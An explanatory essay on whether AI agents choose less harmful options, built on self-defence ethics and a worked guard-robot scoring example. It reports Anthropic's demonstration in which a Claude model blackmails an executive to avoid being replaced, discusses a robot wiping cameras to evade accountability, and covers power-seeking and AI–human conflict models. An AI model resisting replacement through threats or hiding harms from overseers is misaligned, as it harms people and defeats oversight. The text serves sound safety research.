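# Whether an AI should be expected to prefer non-lethal and less harmful options

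## What counts as a less harmful alternative?

An AI system can often reach its goal in more than one way, and some ways hurt people more than others. A guard robot that carries a stun device and a gun can stop an intruder with either. A program told to free up space on a company's server can move old files to cheaper storage or delete them permanently. Some people who work on AI safety expect a capable system to do no more damage than its task requires, since extra damage doesn't help it. Others answer that extra damage may not hinder it either, in which case the system spares people only if its designers or its training have given it a reason to.

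Philosophers have long written about when one person may harm another in self-defence, and how much harm is too much. Most of the useful vocabulary for discussing the same problem with AI comes from that work, and a few terms come from the AI field itself.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal with little step-by-step instruction from a person. The actions can be physical, as with a robot, or commands on a computer. The agent's *objective* is the goal its designers set for it, usually as something they can score. Its *action space* is the set of actions it can take. An objective can be a poor stand-in for what the designers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, calls this failure goal misspecification. An example would be a guard robot scored only on whether the intruder stops moving.

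Many current agents run on a *language model*, an AI model that learns from large amounts of text how to generate, translate or summarise text. Developers build one in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection and picks up a broad range of information. In *post-training*, developers shape its behaviour further, often by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the outputs they want and penalising those they don't.

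### Non-lethal and less harmful

A *non-lethal option* is one that is neither meant nor likely to kill, though it may injure and occasionally does kill. The US military uses the term in roughly this way. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.03E* (2013) covers weapons designed to incapacitate people while minimizing deaths and permanent injuries. Under a related department instruction, the intention is to have "relatively reversible effects", but the chance of death or permanent injury need not be zero.

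Whether one option is less harmful than another depends on how severe and how probable the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether it can be reversed. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of severity and probability. The usual way to combine them is to multiply the severity of each possible harm by its probability and add up the results, which gives the *expected harm*. A disabling gas released through a crowded station to stop one gunman might kill nobody and still injure so many people that a single aimed shot would have done less harm. Destroying someone's eye is worse than breaking their arm partly because the arm heals, and deleting files is worse than archiving them because deleted files may not be recoverable. In the server example, one option is plainly worse than the other even though neither is lethal.

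Who gets hurt also matters. Philosophers call a person *liable* to a harm if inflicting it on him would not violate his rights, usually because of something he has done. Jeff McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, imagines the victim of a murderous attack who has two sure ways of saving herself. She can break the attacker's arm, or incapacitate him painlessly in a way that breaks a bystander's finger. McMahan thinks she should break the arm, even though it is the greater injury, because the attacker has made himself liable to it and the bystander has done nothing.

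Seth Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, counts "morally weighted" harm, in which an injury to the attacker counts for less than the same injury to his victim or a bystander. The discount has limits. McMahan, for example, favours giving a bystander a painful bruise over killing the attacker.

### Necessity and proportionality

Two separate principles limit defensive harm. *Proportionality* requires that the harm not be excessive relative to the good it secures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the example of a woman who has spilled tomato juice on someone's carpet and must accept a slap if she can avoid it only by killing the carpet's owner with a flamethrower. *Necessity* requires that no less harmful alternative would achieve the aim without unacceptable drawbacks. A victim who can stop a murderer by breaking his arm may not kill him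 instead. Criminal law and the law of armed conflict contain versions of both principles.

In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan says that proportionality and necessity differ in what they compare an act with. Proportionality compares it with doing nothing about the threat, while necessity compares it with the other ways of avoiding the threat, including negotiation and retreat. A harm can therefore be proportionate but unnecessary. Killing is a proportionate response to attempted murder, for example, but it is wrong if breaking the attacker's arm would have been enough to stop the attack. An AI system that checked only whether its action did more good than harm, compared with doing nothing, would approve the killing.

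McMahan distinguishes two kinds of proportionality. *Narrow* proportionality applies to people who are liable to some harm, and it can permit fairly severe harm to them. For example, someone who is culpably torturing another person may be liable to be killed, even though death is a greater harm than the torture. *Wide* proportionality applies to everyone else, and it permits harming a bystander as a side effect only if doing so prevents a substantially greater harm to others.

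Necessary but disproportionate harm is rarer, and it takes a contrived case to produce it. Lazar imagines a defender who is about to suffer a broken wrist while standing on a pressure pad. If he stays put, a dart kills his attacker. If he steps off, a different dart puts the attacker in hospital for a year. Stepping off is the least harmful thing he can do, so it passes the necessity test, but a year in hospital is out of proportion to a wrist. The necessity test ranks the options that actually exist. The proportionality test uses a *baseline* of doing no harm, even when nobody in the situation can manage that. (Lazar would still have the man step off, as the lesser evil.)

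Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, argues that the necessity condition is not intrinsic to justified self-defence, and that culpable attackers forfeit certain rights against unnecessary force too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related dispute about liability. Internalists hold that nobody can be liable to more than the least harmful means of stopping him. Externalists hold that liability depends on what the attacker did, regardless of the victim's options. Externalists can still call an unnecessary killing wrong, but they struggle to explain why it wrongs the person who dies.

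The dispute over liability makes little difference to what a machine should do, because both sides can require it to choose the lesser harm. Steinhoff's position could weaken that requirement, but only against culpable attackers, and a robot that detects a man with a gun may be unable to tell whether he is culpable.

### How much effectiveness to give up

Suppose the less harmful option is slightly less likely to succeed. Under *strict necessity*, a defender doesn't have to choose it, because only alternatives with at least an equal chance of success count. Under *weighed necessity*, a defender may have to accept a small loss of effectiveness to spare someone a large harm. McMahan calls these the traditional and the trade-off interpretations, and he rejects the traditional one.

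So does Lazar, who varies the odds in a single example. A defender can shoot his attacker dead, with a 0.9 chance of saving his own life, or disarm her and break one of her ribs. Suppose disarming her has a 0.5 chance of working. If he had to do the least harm that gave him *some* chance, he would have to disarm her, even if the chance were only 0.1, which can't be right. Now suppose disarming her has a 0.85 chance. Under strict necessity, he may kill her for the extra 0.05, and that seems wrong too. Treating "similar" chances as equal would require a cutoff for similarity, and the same counterexamples would arise around that cutoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches compatible verdicts with other numbers: killing with a 0.9 chance of success seems necessary when the alternative is breaking the attacker's arm with a 0.1 chance, but perhaps not when that chance is 0.7.

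McMahan also considers a case with bystanders, in which ten culpable attackers are about to kill 100 people. A rescuer can kill all ten, with a 99 percent chance of saving the 100, or kill one attacker in a way that is certain to save them but also kills two bystanders. The second option is more likely to succeed and kills three people instead of ten. McMahan grants that it is proportionate, given the 100 lives at stake, but he still thinks the rescuer must kill the ten attackers and accept the one percent risk. Strict necessity would rule out killing the ten.

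Lazar's own definition is a test on pairs of options. Write H(A) for the morally weighted harm that option A risks inflicting and P(A) for the morally weighted harm that it can be expected to prevent. Then A is necessary only if, for every less harmful option B,

H(A) − H(B) ≤ P(A) − P(B).

The extra harm of A over B must bring at least as much extra protection. If B is "do nothing", both of its terms are zero and the inequality becomes H(A) ≤ P(A), which is the proportionality test. So where doing nothing is possible, a disproportionate harm is never necessary. Lazar uses these numbers to show the structure of the comparison and does not claim that anyone in a fight has them.

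McMahan offers a method that needs no formula. He treats the less harmful option as what will happen by default, then asks whether the greater harm would be proportionate as a way of avoiding the extra harm the victim would suffer under that default. If a victim can stop her would-be killer without killing him but would be bruised, killing him would only spare her a bruise, which is not nearly enough to justify it. If she would instead suffer two broken legs, killing him might be proportionate. McMahan also raises a problem for his own method. Option A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C, because different considerations can matter in different pairs. Someone who compares the options two at a time may therefore choose the wrong one.

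### A guard robot with four options

The following case is invented, numbers included. A guard robot faces an armed intruder who is threatening one bystander. It has four options.

| Option | Chance that the bystander lives | Chance that the intruder dies | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn and lock the doors | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Stun device | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Shoot after a warning | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
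| Shoot without warning | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The scores come from a simple rule:

score = (chance the bystander lives) − w × (chance the intruder dies)

Here w is the *harm weight*, which sets how heavily harm to others counts against success at the aim. At w = 0 the intruder's death doesn't affect the score. At w = 1 his life counts as much as the bystander's, and the stun device scores highest.

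Shooting without warning is a *needlessly harmful option* because shooting after a warning protects the bystander equally well and is less likely to kill. This is true however little the intruder's life matters, as long as it matters at all. Shooting without warning can still be a proportionate option. If the bystander would certainly die without help, doing nothing scores 0, and at w = 1 shooting without warning also scores 0. But if the intruder is liable to defensive force, his life counts for less than the bystander's, so w falls below 1 and shooting without warning scores better than doing nothing.

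Strict necessity rules out only shooting without warning, because neither of the gentler options gives the bystander a 0.95 chance of living. Weighed necessity also counts against shooting after a warning. It raises the bystander's chance of living by 0.03 and the intruder's chance of dying by 0.89, compared with using the stun device. That trade is acceptable only if the bystander's life counts for about thirty times as much as the intruder's. Lazar gives attackers' lives less weight but balks at killing one for a 0.05 increase in the chance of a successful defense, so he would presumably balk here too.

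The option that harms the intruder least is not automatically the right one either. Locking the doors does not itself kill anyone, but it leaves the bystander with a 0.20 chance of dying, compared with 0.08 for the stun device. Lazar says that a person defending himself may accept extra risk because he is reluctant to hurt his attacker. A guard robot is a third party, and McMahan suspects that a third party with a duty to protect the victim is not permitted to make that choice for her, though he leaves the question open.

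The scoring rule is cruder than the ethics behind it. It counts only deaths, so a stun device that left the intruder paralysed would score the same as one that knocked him down for a minute. It assumes away McMahan's puzzle about A, B and C by giving every option a single number. It also uses w alone to represent everything about the intruder's liability. Lazar argues that the less confident a defender is that the threat is unjustified, the more weight the target's interests should carry. If the armed man might be an off-duty police officer, w should go up.

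### Which options are on the list

The table's four rows are stipulated in the example. In a real case, someone has to decide what belongs in the table, and that depends partly on how they describe the aim. Locking the doors is an alternative to shooting if the aim is to keep the bystander alive, but not if the aim is to disable the intruder, however well it protects people.

McMahan holds that necessity compares only means to the same end. Others find this too narrow, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case that supports them. A rescuer has time to save only one of two people under attack. He can save Alice only by killing her attacker, but he can save Vicky by making a loud noise that scares her attacker away. Killing is necessary to save Alice but not to save a life. If necessity should be judged against the broader end, designers can't make a harm necessary just by writing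 a narrow objective.

Defenders can also eliminate their own less harmful options. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man under attack destroys his Taser, leaving himself only his gun. Killing is now his only way to save himself, yet he seems unlikely to satisfy the necessity requirement. Leaving the Taser at home on a day when he expected the attack seems little better. The objection to his killing weakens as keeping the gentler option becomes more burdensome. A company that fits a guard robot with a gun but no stun device is in much the same position as the man who left his Taser at home.

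A less harmful option may exist without the defender knowing about it. In Lazar's example, a defender shoots an attacker dead, unaware that a hidden button under his desk would have raised a barrier between them. The killing was unnecessary given all the facts, but necessary given the evidence a reasonable person in the defender's place would have had. Lazar prefers to judge by the evidence. He points out that almost every defensive killing had some less lethal alternative, if only a shot in exactly the right place, so judging by all the facts would condemn nearly all of them.

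He leaves open when evidence counts as available, which matters a good deal for a machine. If the robot's memory held a floor plan with the button marked on it, the evidence was there, even if the software never searched the plan for a way to avoid shooting.

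## What does it mean to overlook a less harmful alternative?

Suppose a guard robot shoots an intruder whom a stun device would have stopped. There are five possible explanations:

1. The robot had no stun device.
2. It had one, but its software never listed the device among its options.
3. It listed the device but misjudged it, for example by underestimating how well it works.
4. It judged the device correctly but gave too little weight to the intruder's life.
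5. It wanted the intruder dead, in the sense that its scoring rule counted his death as a gain.

The same explanations apply to a program that deletes files it could have archived. It may have had no access to cheaper storage, or had access but never evaluated it as an option. It may have overestimated how long the transfer would take. It may have given no weight to whether anyone could get the files back, or someone may have built it to destroy them.

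### One shooting, several causes

If the harm weight w in the guard robot's scoring rule is 0.1, the intruder's life counts a tenth as much as the bystander's. A robot that lists all four options and rates them correctly gives locking the doors 0.80, the stun device 0.919, shooting after a warning 0.86 and shooting without warning 0.855, so it uses the stun device.

If the stun device is not on the robot's list of options, shooting after a warning has the best remaining score, so the robot shoots. The robot also shoots if the device is on the list but the robot rates its chance of success at 0.60 instead of 0.92, because the device's score then falls to 0.60 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.599.

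| State of the robot | Stun device's score | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Full list, correct estimates, w = 0.1 | 0.919 | Stuns |
| No stun device, w = 0.1 | none | Shoots after a warning (0.86) |
| Device not listed, w = 0.1 | none | Shoots after a warning (0.86) |
| Device's success rated at 0.60, w = 0.1 | 0.599 | Shoots after a warning (0.86) |
| Full list, correct estimates, w = 0.02 | 0.920 | Shoots after a warning (0.932) |
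| Full list, correct estimates, w = −0.1 | 0.921 | Shoots without warning (1.045) |

An investigator who saw only the shooting couldn't tell most of these robots apart. Only the one with a negative harm weight behaves differently, because it skips the warning to make the death more likely.

The error about the stun device doesn't have to be as large as the one in the table. At w = 0.1, the robot shoots if it estimates the device's chance of success at below about 0.86. An error about harm would have to be much larger to make the robot shoot. It would have to believe that the stun device kills more than 60 percent of the time, or that shooting after a warning kills less than 31 percent of the time. When a system gives harm little weight, slightly underestimating how well gentler methods work can be enough to make it choose a violent one.

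It matters which explanation is right, because a remedy for one can be a poor remedy for another. Suppose the designers respond to the shooting by raising w, when the problem is that the stun device on the robot's belt isn't on the list. Once w passes about 0.17, the robot stops shooting and locks the doors instead. That gives the bystander a 0.80 chance of living, but the stun device would have given her a 0.92 chance.

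### Which explanations count as overlooking

To test whether a system overlooked a less harmful option, we can give it a complete list of its options with accurate estimates, leave its harm weight unchanged, and see whether it now chooses that option. The robot with w = 0.1 and an incomplete list would switch to the stun device, and so would the one that rated the device at 0.60, so both overlooked it. The robot with w = 0.02 already has the full list and correct estimates, and it shoots anyway. A robot could also have both a low weight and an incomplete list. If completing the list would not change its choice, attributing the death to an oversight would be misleading.

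A robot can overlook a less harmful option either by never considering it or by considering it and underrating it. In ordinary speech, "overlook" usually means only the first, but both failures are mistakes about the facts, and better information fixes both. They are also hard to tell apart in practice, because many programs discard options after a rough first estimate. *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) mentions AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that used a neural network's estimates to narrow down the moves it searched. If a program like that drops a gentle option after giving it a low first estimate, we could equally say that it misjudged the option or that it never properly listed it.

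A robot can't overlook a stun device it doesn't have, but its designers may have overlooked it. That depends on why they left it out, and the same five explanations apply to them. If they never thought of the device, or wrongly believed it wouldn't work, they overlooked it. If they knew it would work but wanted to save money, they gave too little weight to the people the robot might shoot. If no suitable device existed, they lacked the means too.

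Ordinary moral judgment seems to divide responsibility in a similar way. In the experiments in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, participants said that people had moral obligations even when they were unable to fulfil them, but whether participants blamed someone depended heavily on what that person was able to do. These results don't prove that the participants were right, but their distinction is a sensible way to think about the robot. The intruder's death can be a wrong that someone should have prevented, even if the robot had no way of preventing it.

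Lack of means probably excuses software agents less often than it excuses robots. An agent that can run any command on a server can usually archive a file instead of deleting it, and is more likely to overlook that option than to lack it. Even a poorly equipped system may be able to hand the problem to a person. A robot with no stun device, for example, might still have been able to call a human guard.

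### How much searching is enough

No agent can consider everything it could do. The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon used the term *bounded rationality* for decision-making with limited time, information and computing power. He argued that people often *satisfice*, meaning they look through their options until they find one that is good enough.

Satisficing saves time, but the order of the search can determine which option is chosen. Suppose the guard robot at w = 0.1 accepts the first option that scores at least 0.85. Three of its four options pass, including shooting without warning. If it considers that one first, it shoots without considering the stun device. A robot that went through its options from least to most harmful would reject locking the doors, at 0.80, and stop at the stun device, the least harmful option that passes, without having to consider the other two.

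Searching can also cost lives. If the robot spends a minute thinking, the intruder may kill the bystander in the meantime. Further search is worthwhile only if

(chance of finding a better option) × (how much better it would be) > (cost of the delay).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stun device isn't on the list, the robot has a 0.5 chance of finding it by searching, and each second of delay lowers the bystander's chance of survival by 0.01. At w = 0.1, finding the device would raise the robot's best score from 0.86 to 0.919. The expected gain from searching is half the difference, about 0.03, so it is worth searching for up to three seconds. At w = 1, the best listed option is locking the doors, which scores 0.80, and finding the device would raise the score to 0.91, so it is worth searching for up to five and a half seconds.

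So the less a robot cares about harm, the less reason it has to look for a way to avoid it. At w = 0.04, the robot would choose the stun device if someone pointed it out, but only by a margin of 0.0056, and it would be worth spending only about a quarter of a second looking for it. By the test above, this robot has overlooked the device, but the oversight is much harder to excuse because the robot cared so little about harm that it had little reason to look.

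Courts judge negligence by what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's position, not by how much care the defendant thought was worth taking. Professionals generally have to meet the standard of a competent member of their profession. The equivalent standard for an AI system would be what a competent agent would have found with the same equipment, information and time, if it had given the harm its proper weight. By that standard, a robot that misses the stun device on its own belt hasn't searched adequately, but one that doesn't think of setting off the sprinklers to distract the intruder may well have searched adequately.

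It is less clear who the competent agent should be. Comparing a machine with a human guard might be too lenient if the machine can check a thousand options in a second, or too strict if it can't recognise a fire door. Comparing it with a well-designed system of the same kind avoids both problems, though it may be hard to say what such a system could do when the technology is new.

Time pressure is also a weaker excuse for a machine than for a person, because much of the search for alternatives can happen in advance. The designers can list the robot's equipment, the building's doors and the people it can call months before anyone breaks in, when spending a few more hours on the search does the bystander no harm.

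### How people come up with options

People in an emergency don't usually consider every possible action. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research on this in *How we know what not to think* and found that by default people consider actions that are both likely to occur and generally valuable.

Part of the evidence comes from Phillips and Cushman (2017), *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*. Participants read short stories about people with a problem, such as a car that breaks down on the way to the airport, and judged whether various solutions were possible or impossible. The 144 solutions included ordinary ones (taking a taxi), immoral ones (hijacking a car), irrational ones (selling the car for a ride) and physically impossible ones. Half of the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the other half had no time limit.

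*By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (Phillips, 2017) reports that people who had to hurry called immoral or irrational solutions impossible almost 40 percent of the time, while people who had time to think rarely did. The effect was smaller for irrational acts than for immoral ones, and hurrying made no real difference to judgments about ordinary acts.

This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that people tend to leave out harmful options when they are rushed. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the finding and showed that it depends on how immoral the act is, with different results for killing a person and torturing a child. They also expected a wartime setting, in which killing enemy fighters is permissible, to change what people treated as possible, but it didn't do so in the way they had predicted.

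But the researchers in these experiments gave participants the solutions and had them say yes or no, so the participants didn't have to think of any themselves. Someone can quickly dismiss hijacking a car and still fail to think of a harmless way to get to the airport.

In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) came closer to studying how people generate options. They asked 100 people for the first number that came to mind for everyday quantities, such as the hours of TV a person could watch in a day. Another 100 people gave either the average or the ideal amount. For 26 of the 40 quantities, the typical first number was between the average and the ideal, about twice as many as expected by chance.

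A second experiment used a made-up hobby called flubbing. The researchers showed 400 people how many minutes each of 100 flubbers had spent on it, with a grade for how healthy each amount was, and then asked for the first number of minutes that came to mind. The answers averaged about 34 minutes among people who had learned that a lot of flubbing was unhealthy, and 60 among those who had learned that it was healthy. When asked for the average amount they had seen, the same two groups said about 41 and 49 minutes. So the health information affected what came to mind more than it affected people's estimates of the average.

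Bear and colleagues then compared two explanations. In one, an amount comes to mind more easily if it is common and also, separately, if it is good. In the other, the two qualities multiply, so an amount has to be both reasonably common and reasonably good to come to mind easily. The multiplying model fit the answers much better. If options for action work the same way, an option ten times as good as another but a hundred times rarer would come to mind only a tenth as often. A guard who has practised with a gun every week but has never set off a sprinkler to distract someone is unlikely to think of the sprinkler, even if it is a good idea.

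Some researchers dispute that options come to mind because they are good. Mills and Phillips (2022), in *What comes to mind?*, point out that when people think of crimes, they probably think of murder before jaywalking. They argue that people search by whichever features are most relevant to a category, and that in many everyday decisions those features happen to indicate a good option. In their study, people listed members of seven categories, including zoo animals, jobs and vegetables. The features that made it easiest to list members of a category also tended to predict which members came to mind, with a correlation of 0.61. Some of those features, such as how dangerous an animal is, have little to do with value or go against it.

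Nautilus, a science magazine, describes an experiment in which people imagined taking children who were afraid of large animals to the zoo, with time to see only one animal. Large and dangerous animals still came to mind first, though people then chose something cute. If people think of ways to stop an armed man as they think of zoo animals, the striking and forceful options may come to mind first, and a guard who has to act immediately may never consider any others.

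### What is known about language models

There is much less evidence about which options language models bring up. Sivaprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, questions like those of Bear and colleagues. They asked it for the average amount, the ideal amount and the first number that came to mind, ten times each. In 24 of the 36 categories they analysed, the first number was on the ideal side of the average, which they took as evidence that the model leans towards what is good.

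That result is weaker than it looks. In 25 of the 36 categories, GPT-4's average first number was between 2 and 4, whatever the question was about. For calories in a day it was 3.7, which counts as leaning towards the ideal because GPT-4 gave 2,400 as the average and 2,000 as the ideal. A program that answered "3" to every question would have leaned towards the ideal in 26 categories, two more than GPT-4 did.

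Their experiment with an invented hobby is more convincing, since the model couldn't have learned anything about the hobby beforehand. They gave GPT-4 a hundred amounts of time, each with a grade, and the first number it gave shifted towards the amounts with better grades. But a number of hours is very different from a plan of action, so the experiment doesn't establish whether a model that has to free up space on a server will come up with the option of archiving before the option of deleting.

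### A model that listed five options

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so a transcript can sometimes help explain why a model didn't take a gentler option. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a demonstration in which Claude Sonnet 3.6 managed email for a fictional company, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. From the emails, it learned that an executive called Kyle Johnson was having an affair and would replace it in seven minutes with a system that had a more global focus.

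The model listed five options with their pros and cons: do nothing, threaten to expose the affair unless Johnson cancelled the replacement, tell his wife, tell all the employees, or email Johnson and suggest that they discuss the situation. It described the last option as professional, but unlikely to succeed and too slow. It then sent Johnson a thinly veiled threat.

So the model did think of the polite email, but rejected it because it probably wouldn't prevent the replacement. Misjudging the email's chances would also count as overlooking it, but the model's estimate seems realistic. Johnson had already decided to go ahead, and seven minutes left little time to change his mind. In later text-only versions of the scenario, Anthropic deliberately implied that employees had already tried to persuade him and failed. The email's poor chances don't justify blackmail, since a company is entitled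 to replace its own software.

The most likely explanation is that the model gave too little weight to the harm. The drawbacks it listed for the blackmail, that it might backfire and would leave evidence, were risks to the plan, not harms to Johnson. However, this is only one transcript, and a model's written reasoning may leave out things that affected its choice. A better check would be to rerun the scenario with clear signs that a polite email would work. If the model then sent one, the weight it gives to harm would be low but probably not zero, which would fit Anthropic's report that models generally preferred ethical routes when they had them.

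The list of five also omitted some options, such as writing to the board to object openly to the replacement. But the model had already rejected the polite email as too slow and unlikely to work, and it would probably have rejected this option for the same reasons.

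## Does intelligence by itself lead an agent to prefer less harm?

Better planning removes some causes of needless harm. A more intelligent guard robot is less likely to leave the stun device off its list of options or to underestimate how well the device works. But the robot with w = 0.02 had a full list and correct estimates, and it still shot the intruder. More intelligence would not have saved him unless it also raised the harm weight or gave the robot some other reason not to shoot.

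People who write about advanced AI disagree about whether intelligence by itself would lead an agent to prefer less harm. Some think an agent can be extremely intelligent and completely indifferent to the people it harms. Others think even an indifferent agent would usually avoid killing people, because killing tends to have bad consequences for the killer. A third group thinks a sufficiently intelligent agent would recognise that needless harm is wrong and avoid it for that reason.

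### How small a weight is enough

The guard robot prefers the stun device to shooting after a warning when

0.92 − 0.01w > 0.95 − 0.90w.

This rearranges to w > 0.03/0.89, or about 0.034. The robot uses the stun device above that weight and shoots below it, so even a robot that valued the intruder's life at a twentieth of the bystander's would stun him.

If the stun device protected the bystander as well as the gun does, the threshold would be zero, so any positive weight would be enough.

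If the weight is exactly zero, shooting after a warning and shooting without one both score 0.95, so the robot is indifferent between them. Its choice may depend on something as arbitrary as which option comes first on the list. With any positive weight, it prefers to warn first.

Exact ties are also easy to break. Suppose that a warning lowers the bystander's chance of living by 0.001, because it gives the intruder a moment to fire. At w = 0, the robot will then never warn anyone. It prefers shooting after a warning to shooting without one only if w is greater than 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. An agent that is indifferent to harm has no reason to do extra damage for its own sake, but it will do any amount of damage to improve its chance of success even slightly.

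### Can an intelligent agent be indifferent?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be far better than any person at all of these skills and use them only to count the grains of sand on an island.

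The guard robot illustrates this. One part of its software predicts the results of each option, and another contains w. Its designers could change w from 1 to 0 without making its predictions any worse. Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis, such as that a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and that an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But neither exception gives an intelligent agent a reason to spare people.

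The thesis is only about what is possible, though. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. We can't infer from this how likely indifference is in the systems people build. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal than one with human-like values, but he wrote that before developers began training AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing. It takes experiments to find out how much restraint such training supplies.

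An agent that is indifferent to people might still not leave them alone. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies, because both are useful for achieving other goals. He calls the tendencies "drives". Bostrom, who makes a similar argument, finds the word misleading because people can have good reasons to do something, such as filing their tax returns, without having a drive to do it.

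Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources an agent uses. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32, and keep checking as long as this didn't require giving up anything it valued. So expecting a capable system to do no more damage than its task requires isn't very reassuring, because a task can always be done slightly more reliably.

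### An agent that takes what it can use

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns this argument into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region. An action can change the region's state, use up resources and produce new ones. Resources can be energy, matter, technology or anything else that lets the agent do more. The agent assigns each region a value based on its final state, adds up the values, and follows the plan with the highest total.

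The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it values every state of that region equally. If people live in such a region, whether the agent leaves them alone depends on what it can get there.

A *cheap lunch* is a plan for extracting resources from a region that yields at least as many resources as it uses. Building solar panels takes energy, for example, but the panels eventually produce more than that. The first theorem is that if one of the agent's best plans leaves enough resources unused for a cheap lunch, then at least one best plan includes extracting resources from the region. The agent loses nothing by extracting them, just as the guard robot loses nothing by skipping the warning when w = 0.

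The second theorem replaces "at least one" with "every". If the extra resources would let the agent reach a higher total in the other regions than it could without them, then every best plan includes extracting them.

The third theorem covers an agent that cares slightly about the region. Let Δu be the difference in value, to the agent, between the region's best state and its worst. The agent still extracts the resources whenever

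(total elsewhere with the extra resources) > u + Δu.

In the proof, an agent that extracts nothing gets at most u elsewhere, plus the value of the region in its best state. An agent that extracts the resources gets more than u + Δu elsewhere, plus at least the value of the region in its worst state. The second total is always larger.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that u is 100 and the resources would raise the total elsewhere to 103. If Δu is 2, the agent takes them, even if that ruins the region. If Δu is 5, the theorem doesn't determine what the agent does, because that depends on how much damage the extraction causes. The guard robot's threshold has the same form. The robot shoots when a gain of 0.03 for the bystander outweighs 0.89w.

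This doesn't show that the agent would use violence. Buying timber from a village would count as extracting resources from it, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their agent would trade with people as long as trade brought in more than force did. But an indifferent agent gives no weight to harm to the villagers, so it treats them gently only when doing so brings in at least as much as force would.

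Caring about a region may not protect the people in it either. In an example that Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the Bit Universe, each region is a row of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a digit to get a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a digit. If it gives one region no weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, it burns all or all but one of that region's digits. If it gives the region some weight, it burns the 0s there or turns them into 1s, leaving at most one 0. Anyone who lived there and wanted to keep the 0s would still lose them. A harm weight therefore has to cover what is bad for the people there, not just how the agent wants their surroundings to be.

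Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI could take the resources of both space and Earth. They are answering the objection that space contains far more resources than Earth, so the AI would have no need to compete with people. The AI would leave Earth alone only if collecting Earth's resources used more than it gained, which seems unlikely when an average square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day.

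A more serious limitation is that the model assumes an agent that always finds the best plan, which no real system does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can't determine when a more limited agent would start to behave this way. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assesses the related claim that capable agents will seek power because it is useful for a wide range of goals. He finds some truth in the claim but thinks it may have limited predictive value.

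### Restraint out of self-interest

An agent that gives no weight to harm can still have reasons not to kill. The victim's friends or government may retaliate, and a dead person can't trade or work. Killing is also irreversible, which matters if the agent might later need the person. Similarly, a program that gives no weight to preserving a company's files has a reason to archive them rather than delete them if it may need them for its own task.

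Suppose the guard robot has w = 0, but its owner may take it out of service if someone dies. Let q be the chance that anyone holds the robot to account for a death, and let c be the cost to the robot, measured on the same scale as its score. Then

score = (chance the bystander lives) − q × c × (chance the intruder dies).

The expected penalty, q × c, replaces w. The robot uses the stun device if the expected penalty is more than about 0.034. If c is 0.5, a 0.1 chance of being held to account gives an expected penalty of 0.05, so the robot uses the stun device. A 0.05 chance gives 0.025, so it shoots.

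This substitute is less reliable than a real harm weight. If nobody can respond, q is zero, and the penalty disappears however large c is. The robot may also be able to lower q itself. With a penalty of 0.05, the stun device scores 0.9195. Shooting the intruder and then wiping the security cameras scores 0.95, minus any reduction for the wiping, so the robot does that if the reduction is less than about 0.03. A robot with a real harm weight of 0.05 would gain nothing by hiding the death. The penalty also gives little protection to an intruder whom nobody will miss.

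### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue in detail that self-interest could keep the peace between people and AI systems, but only if the law changes. They treat humans and AIs as two players, each of whom can attack or ignore the other. In their model, shutting an AI down or retraining it counts as an attack because it stops the AI from pursuing its goals. Their argument depends only on how the payoffs compare, not on their exact values.

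| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. A side that attacks gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side also attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

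The threat of retaliation can give an attacker reason to do more harm. An AI that killed one executive to avoid being shut down could expect reprisals from many other people. Salib and Goldstein therefore think that either side, if it attacked, would try to disable the other permanently. Their game doesn't include limited attacks, so it doesn't show whether an AI that seized power would kill people or only keep them from interfering. That might depend on whether the AI had even a slight concern for them.

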